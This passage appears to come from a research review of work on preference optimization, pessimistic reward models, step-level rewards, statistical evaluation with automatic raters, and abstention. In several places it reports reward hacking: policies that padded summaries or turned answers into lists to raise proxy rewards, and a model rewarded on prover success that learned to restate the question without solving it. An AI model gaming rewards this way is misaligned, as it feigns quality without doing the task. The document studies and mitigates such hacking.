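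If the pairs cover every possible prompt and response, minimizing this loss gives the same policy as RLHF with the same reward model. No dataset covers them all, but the pairs don't need human labels, so developers can generate as many as they like. They can also compute all the scores before training starts, using a reward model much larger than the policy. Fisch and colleagues note that two other groups, led by Xin Mao and Zhaolin Gao, independently proposed the same basic loss. Mao's group also used it offline, and Gao's used it online.

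### Preparing for a wrong reward model

Distillation copies the reward model's mistakes along with everything else. To guard against this, Fisch and colleagues used pessimism, which means optimizing for the worst case among several plausible reward models. For a set $\mathcal{S}$ of reward models, they look for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement over the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

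In the two-response example, suppose three reward models score the first response higher than the second by 1, 2 and 3. The improvement is smallest under the first model, so the cautious policy again gives the first response a probability of 73%. If a fourth model scores the responses equally, no change is sure to be an improvement, so the probability stays at 50%.

Training a policy against a whole set of reward models at once would be awkward, so the team used an approximation:

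$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term alone isn't cautious, because it lets the policy match whichever reward model it fits best. The added KL penalty makes the objective cautious by favouring reward models whose ideal policy is close to the reference. Its arguments are in the opposite order from those of the KL penalty in RLHF, so it becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to a response that the reference policy often produces. This directly counters the collapse that DPO allows.

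This approach depends on the choice of reward models. If none of them closely matches what people want, guarding against the worst case among them offers little protection. If the set is too broad, some model in it will penalize almost any change, and the policy will barely move from the reference.

### A test with misleading preferences

The main experiment used TL;DR. The team trained an "oracle" reward model on the human comparisons and relabelled all the pairs with it, so that they could measure success against the source of the labels. They then selected sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Before this selection, the longer summary had won 61% of the time, so in a set where it won only 20%, the oracle wrongly appeared to prefer shorter summaries.

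All policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model. The team compared DPO and a related method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), with distillation from one reward model and with pessimistic distillation from five. The training sets for the five reward models differed in how often the longer summary was preferred, again from 20% to 80% of the time.

Every method improved on the policy's original oracle score of about −1. When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the group of five generally did best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best. Ordinary DPO with the KL penalty added had no advantage over distillation, which suggests that much of the improvement came from distillation.

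The group of five reward models helped because the policy could match one that lacked the bias in the policy's own training data. When that data favoured short summaries, the policy usually matched the reward models trained on data that favoured long summaries. But the team had built the group around length because they knew length was the problem. An ensemble of versions of one reward model, saved at different points in its training, brought no gain. Developers who don't know which bias to expect would have a harder time choosing the reward models.

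Without a deliberate bias, the methods performed about equally well. The next table gives results on Helpfulness, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the automatic rater.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the original policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Distillation from one reward model against the original policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| Pessimistic distillation from several against the original policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
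| Distillation from one reward model against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| Pessimistic distillation from several against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a later pessimistic method that trains several policies with DPO, treats their implicit rewards as separate estimates, and uses the lowest estimate for each response.

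### Pessimism in online training

In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025), Gupta, Fisch and colleagues applied the idea to online training. They wrote that earlier work on ensembles and pessimism, including Fisch's own, had achieved only modest success in standard settings.

Their main method, P3O, replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. This model can represent preferences that no set of scores can, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Training becomes a game in which the policy tries to produce responses that beat an opponent's.

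Plain pessimism can favor untested responses in this game. Suppose people always prefer response A to B, and nobody has compared either with C. Always answering A risks losing every time to C, and always answering C risks losing every time to A. Splitting evenly between A and C guarantees a win rate of at least 25%, so the pessimistic policy gives the untested response half the time. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover well. The opponent can then play only A or B, and answering A guarantees a win rate of at least 50%.

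In practice, P3O plays the policy against a moving average of its own past versions. At each step, it adjusts the policy to win more often and the preference model to make the policy win less often, while penalizing changes to the preference model's predictions on the original data. A variant, PRPO, does the same with a reward model. The team tested the extra restriction on the opponent in small problems with three responses but left it out of the language model experiments, where the reference policy was already similar to the data.

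On TL;DR, P3O's best policy won 65% of comparisons against DPO's best policy and 63% against the best from REINFORCE, a standard online method. P3O's summaries were about as long as the ones people had preferred, while the other methods' summaries grew longer. On Helpfulness, REINFORCE turned nearly every response into a list, and its responses were 40 to 50% longer than P3O's.

Nash-EMA, which also uses a preference model but no pessimism, was the exception. It beat P3O in 67% of the Helpfulness comparisons, and its responses were much longer. The ranking on this task depended on the instructions given to the automatic rater, Gemini 1.5 Flash. P3O and PRPO did far better when the team told it to judge answers on conciseness as well as helpfulness.

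REINFORCE also stayed closer to the reference policy on TL;DR than P3O did, even though only REINFORCE padded its summaries, so distance from the reference is a poor measure of hacking. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argued that KL penalties rule out good policies unnecessarily. They trained a reward model to give low scores to responses that would exploit it, while still fitting the human comparisons. When they used it to choose among sampled TL;DR summaries, the win rate against human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy they trained on this reward model without a KL penalty did about as well as DPO or better, despite moving far from its starting point.

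Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that cautious offline training can increase reward hacking during later online training. They trained a policy with DPO at three values of $\beta$ and then trained each version online. Their measure of accumulated hacking rose from 31.1 at the lowest value to 145.8 at the highest. The evidence is thin because they tested only three settings, and the gap between proxy and true reward that they used to detect hacking was negative for most of the training. They also tied the strength of the online penalty to $\beta$, so the effect of cautious offline training can't be separated from that of the later penalty. They varied only the pull towards the reference policy, which is different from optimizing for the worst of several reward models.

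### Rewarding steps in reasoning

For mathematics problems with known answers, developers can check solutions automatically instead of asking people which they prefer. But checking only the final answer doesn't show which steps helped. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), which Fisch co-wrote with Eisenstein, Berant and others, therefore rewarded each step by how much it changed the chance of reaching the right answer.

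Suppose a step in one attempt lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, while a step in another raises it from 20% to 40%. A search that ranks attempts by their current chance of success favours the first, although only the second step made progress. The team combined the current chance with the change each step made, so that promising attempts still got some credit.

They measured progress with a separate model, called the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point. The policy's own progress would add nothing, because the standard reinforcement learning algorithm already accounts for it. A very weak prover fails from almost any point, and a very strong one succeeds even after a useless step, so neither one's results separate good steps from bad. Reward hacking appeared when the team rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance.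 The policy learned to restate the question and never solve it.

A prover of moderate strength worked best. One option was to use the policy itself as the prover, letting it make four attempts and keeping the best. If a step raises the chance of success in a single attempt from 5% to 10%, it raises the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds from 19% to 34%, which makes the progress easier to detect. The prover could even be weaker than the policy. In one search test, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

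Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict this progress and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems. Searching with step rewards was more than 8% more accurate than scoring only finished solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, step rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% and needed only a fifth to a sixth as much data to reach a given accuracy. Earlier automated step rewards had gained only 1 to 2%.

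## How can models be evaluated with few human labels, and can they learn what they do not know?

Human ratings are the usual standard for measuring how good a model's responses are, but collecting more than a few hundred is slow and costly. An automatic rater, a model that judges another model's output in place of a person, can score thousands of responses cheaply, but it may be consistently too generous or too harsh. This bias can get worse when developers keep adjusting a model to raise its automatic score, which is another form of reward hacking. Since 2024, Fisch has co-written several papers on combining a few human ratings with many automatic ones.

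### Correcting an automatic rater

These papers build on a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), mainly for scientific data. Suppose an automatic rater $f$ has scored $N$ outputs, and people have also given ratings $Y$ to a random sample of $n$. The estimate of the average human rating is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j-f(X_j)\big)$$

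The first term is the average automatic rating over all the outputs. The second is the average gap between human and automatic ratings on the outputs that have both.

Suppose automatic ratings average 0.80 over 10,000 outputs. People also rate 200 of these, and on that sample the human ratings average 0.74 and the automatic ratings 0.82. The automatic ratings are therefore 0.08 too high on the sample, and subtracting 0.08 from 0.80 gives a corrected estimate of 0.72. Adjusting the human average gives the same result. The automatic ratings were 0.02 higher on the sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average, so the estimate falls from 0.74 to 0.72.

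The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true average 95% of the time, is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Because $N$ is large, the interval's width depends mostly on the number of human ratings and on $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$, the variance of the gap between the two ratings. Erratic mistakes by the rater widen the interval, but being too generous by the same amount every time does not, because the correction removes a constant gap.

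If all the ratings in the example are yes or no, the interval depends on how often the person and the rater disagree:

| Disagreements in 200 outputs | Human ratings alone | Prediction-powered inference | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±0.061 | ±0.047 | ±0.045 |
| 48 | ±0.061 | ±0.067 | ±0.058 |

With 24 disagreements, the correction helps as much as about 130 extra human ratings. With 48, it makes the estimate worse. The last column shows PPI++, a later version that multiplies the automatic ratings by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the automatic ratings. The best weight is about 0.75 with 24 disagreements and about 0.35 with 48.

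Developers have to estimate the weight from the same few human ratings, which adds error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ improves on human ratings alone only if the correlation between human and automatic ratings exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human ratings. This threshold is 0.35 for ten human ratings and 0.07 for 200. The method also assumes that the outputs people rate are representative of the rest, and that nobody trained the automatic rater on those ratings. If either assumption fails, the interval can be too narrow or centered on the wrong value.

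### Dividing the outputs into groups

An automatic rater may be reliable on simple factual questions but poor on open-ended ones. Suppose it overrates half the outputs by 0.2 and underrates the other half by 0.2. The errors cancel on average, but a random sample will usually contain more outputs from one half than the other, which makes the correction inaccurate.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, avoid this by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, before people rate any of them. They apply PPI++ within each group, with a separate weight, and average the results in proportion to group size. They also work out that the best number of human ratings for a group is proportional to $w_k\sigma_k$, where $w_k$ is the group's share of the outputs and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of its human ratings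 after subtracting the weighted automatic ones. Since $\sigma_k$ isn't known in advance, they estimated it from the automatic rater's stated confidence.

They tested the method on Seahorse, a collection of human judgments of summaries, to estimate what share of one system's summaries the source document fully supported. They sorted 2,727 summaries into ten groups by automatic score. With 300 human ratings, the method gave an interval about as narrow as 600 ratings would give without an automatic rater. PPI++ without groups narrowed the interval by up to about 10%, and adding groups raised this to about 20%. In a simulation where the rater behaved the same way in both groups, dividing the outputs did not help.

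A useful automatic rater can appear worthless if its quality is uneven. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) construct a case in which the automatic score rises with the true value over half the range and falls over the other half. The overall correlation is zero, so the best single weight is also zero and PPI++ gains nothing. Using the automatic scores only where they rise with the true value reduces the variance by up to 16%.

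In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), Liu, Zou and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from the groups and how much from the correction. They used datasets in which people had already rated everything, hid the ratings, and revealed a quarter of them. Their simple baseline divided the outputs into ten groups by automatic score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and averaged only the human ratings. On three datasets of human preferences, skipping the grouping raised the mean squared error by 7 to 62%. With the groups in place, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1 to 5%.

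This makes the Seahorse result harder to interpret. Fisch and Maynez's team compared their method with ungrouped human ratings and ungrouped PPI++, so the twofold saving doesn't show how much the correction added beyond grouping alone. Liu and colleagues found that the correction helped more when there were fewer or broader groups.

Using the rater's confidence to distribute the human ratings was riskier. Liu and colleagues tried an adapted version of this rule on 19 question-answering systems that must cite evidence. It reduced the error for 13, by almost half in the best case, but raised it by as much as 72% for others. In the worst case, the rater was almost certain that the answers in the top group were good, though people had approved only 77% of them. The rule therefore cut the group's human ratings from 25 to five. Fisch and Maynez's team had warned that an overconfident rater could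 have this effect. The confidence interval remains valid for large samples but gets wider.

### Deciding when to pay for a better rating

Stratification assumes that developers already know how many human ratings they will buy. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), by Angelopoulos, Eisenstein, Berant, Agarwal and Fisch, shows how to calculate that number from the prices of ratings. Angelopoulos and Fisch contributed equally.

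Every output gets a cheap rating, and some also get a better one. If an output has a probability $p$ of getting the better rating, the method divides the gap between the two ratings by $p$. At a probability of 10%, each observed gap counts ten times, to stand in for the nine that nobody checked. A low $p$ therefore lets developers cover more outputs for the same money, but makes the correction noisier. The best fixed probability is

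$$p=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{cheap}}}{c_{\text{better}}}\cdot\frac{D}{V-D}}$$

where the $c$ terms are the prices, $D$ is the average squared gap between the ratings, and $V$ is the variance of the better rating. In the earlier example with 24 disagreements, $D$ is 0.12 and $V$ is about 0.19. If a human rating costs 100 times as much as an automatic one, people should rate about 13% of the outputs. The same precision then costs about 72% as much as it would with human ratings alone. With 48 disagreements, $D$ is larger than $V$, the formula no longer applies, and the developer should use only human ratings.

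In the active version, the probability of getting a better rating varies from one output to the next. It rises with the cheap rater's expected error and is 100% above a certain level of uncertainty.

The team tested both versions on Chatbot Arena, where users compare responses from two models, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The better rater here was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the team treated its majority verdict over ten judgments as the truth. The cheaper rater was a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. To reach a typical error of 0.05, the active version needed about 40% of the budget that the better rater alone would have needed.

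This result relied on comparisons between other models to set the probabilities. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set them from 200 fully rated examples of the new task instead, the gains were smaller. On the full Chatbot Arena data and on a question-answering task with human ratings, the active version was only slightly better than the best fixed probability. An ideal version that knew the cheap rater's actual errors often did much better, so poor estimates of uncertainty were limiting the method. The gain also shrinks when the cheap rater makes large errors or costs nearly as much as the better one.

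### Combining several raters

Developers can often choose among several automatic raters. Cowen-Breen, then an intern at Google DeepMind, and six co-authors including Fisch extended the method to this case. Their version, Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference, sets how many outputs go to each combination of raters and how much weight their scores get, based on the raters' prices and how closely their scores vary together. For example, people can correct an expensive rater on a few outputs, and that rater can correct a cheap one on many more.

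Cowen-Breen and colleagues proved that no other method has a lower worst-case error for the same budget if the variances and correlations are known. In practice, they estimated these from 250 fully rated examples. They tested the method on three tasks: estimating win rates on Chatbot Arena, finding errors in mathematical proofs, and checking facts in biographies. The new method had a lower error than all the existing ones at every budget tested, though the best existing method changed with the budget.

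On Chatbot Arena, the method relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash when the budget was small and added the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the budget grew. Using Pro alone was never the best choice, because its scores tracked human preferences no better than Flash's did. For the proofs, the team stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning and treated each stage as a separate rater. More reasoning made the verdicts more accurate but did not reliably reduce their bias, so even the verdicts reached after the longest reasoning needed correcting. In the biography test, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time at the largest budgets. This shortfall disappeared when the number of fully rated examples grew along with the budget.

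### Declining to answer

These methods estimate how good a model is on average, but a user with a single question needs to know whether the model can answer it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for calibrating when a model should say "I don't know". Fisch was one of its 12 authors.

The model answers the same question several times. The team then asks the model which answers agree, given the question. For example, "London" and "Paris" can both be right if the question asks for any European capital. Each answer's score is the number of others that agree with it. The system gives the highest-scoring answer, or declines to answer if its score is below a threshold.

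The team set the threshold using conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or a refusal. Raising the threshold can't increase the loss, because it only replaces answers with refusals. The rule picks the lowest threshold that meets the chosen error limit.

The team tested this with Google's Gemini Pro against a method that measured confidence by the probability of the response. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, the two did about equally well. On Temporal Sequences, where responses are longer, the agreement score let the model answer more questions within the same error limit. A long response has a low probability even when it is right, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its many tokens. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect agreement score.

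Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that the guarantee limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, rather than the share of its answers that are wrong. A system that declines 80 questions out of 100 and gets ten of the other 20 wrong meets a 10% limit even though half its answers are wrong. They instead derived a lower bound on accuracy among the answers given. Their method estimates confidence partly from how the model's internal representations change from layer to layer, and it averaged 75% correct answers over six datasets. The bound treats the accuracy measured on the calibration questions as exact, so it is only approximate when there are few calibration questions.

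### Learning through collaboration

Conformal abstention adds a filter without changing the model. In *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), Fisch and his co-authors tried to train the model itself to recognize what it knows. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples is awkward for this, because "I don't know" is a good response only if the particular model being trained doesn't know the answer.

Their method, collaborative self-play, has small groups of agents answer questions together. Each agent is a copy of a language model that can use tools and exchange messages. Each agent's search tool covers a different collection of documents, so no agent has access to everything. The group earns a reward for reaching the correct answer and also has an incentive to avoid unnecessary effort.

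Suppose one agent can search medical papers and another can search an encyclopedia. If the first guesses confidently about a film, it may mislead the second and lose the reward for both. If it searches for something it already knows, it wastes effort. The group does best when each agent answers from memory if it can, searches when its tool is likely to help, and admits uncertainty when a partner is better placed to answer. Nobody has to label the right choice for each question.

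In the experiments, the benefits carried over to agents working alone, which became better at using their tools and deciding when to answer. This matters in practice because most assistants don't have a partner with the missing information.

In *MT-PINGEVAL* (2026), Eisenstein, Huot, Fisch, Berant and Mirella Lapata tested whether models can combine information by talking to each other. Two copies of a model play each game, and each has information that the other does not have. In one, each copy sees a position from the same chess game, and they must work out which position came first. In another, one copy describes a picture and the other has to pick it out. In a third, they look for the only person who appears in both of their databases.

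The team gave each player 128 tokens in total and divided them over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Extra turns shouldn't hurt, because players could split a two-turn conversation into shorter messages. More turns should help if the players ask useful questions and adapt to the answers. The team ran 1,000 examples of each game with five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

Performance usually stayed flat or fell as the number of turns rose. When Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about a pair of images with its reasoning mode on, accuracy fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16, but with reasoning off, it rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. Every model got worse at picking out pictures, mainly because the players answered too early. In the photograph game, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average, despite instructions to be certain before answering.

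Scores did rise substantially with more turns in the database game, but the players were mostly guessing one person after another, and more turns gave them more guesses. With 16 turns, a simple program that proposed people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the conversations. In the chess game, the models accepted correct suggestions far more often than wrong ones, so they were not simply too agreeable. They were also not too wordy, since their messages contained a higher share of informative words than human speech did.

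In earlier recordings of people playing a similar photograph game, the players succeeded 86 to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models, and together used about 60 words per conversation. The comparison is rough because people had a harder task in one respect, with 12 wrong pictures to rule out, but they had no word limit and there was always a matching picture. The team concluded that people needed far fewer tokens, but the difference was modest, since the models usually used fewer than 50 of the 128 tokens each player was allowed.
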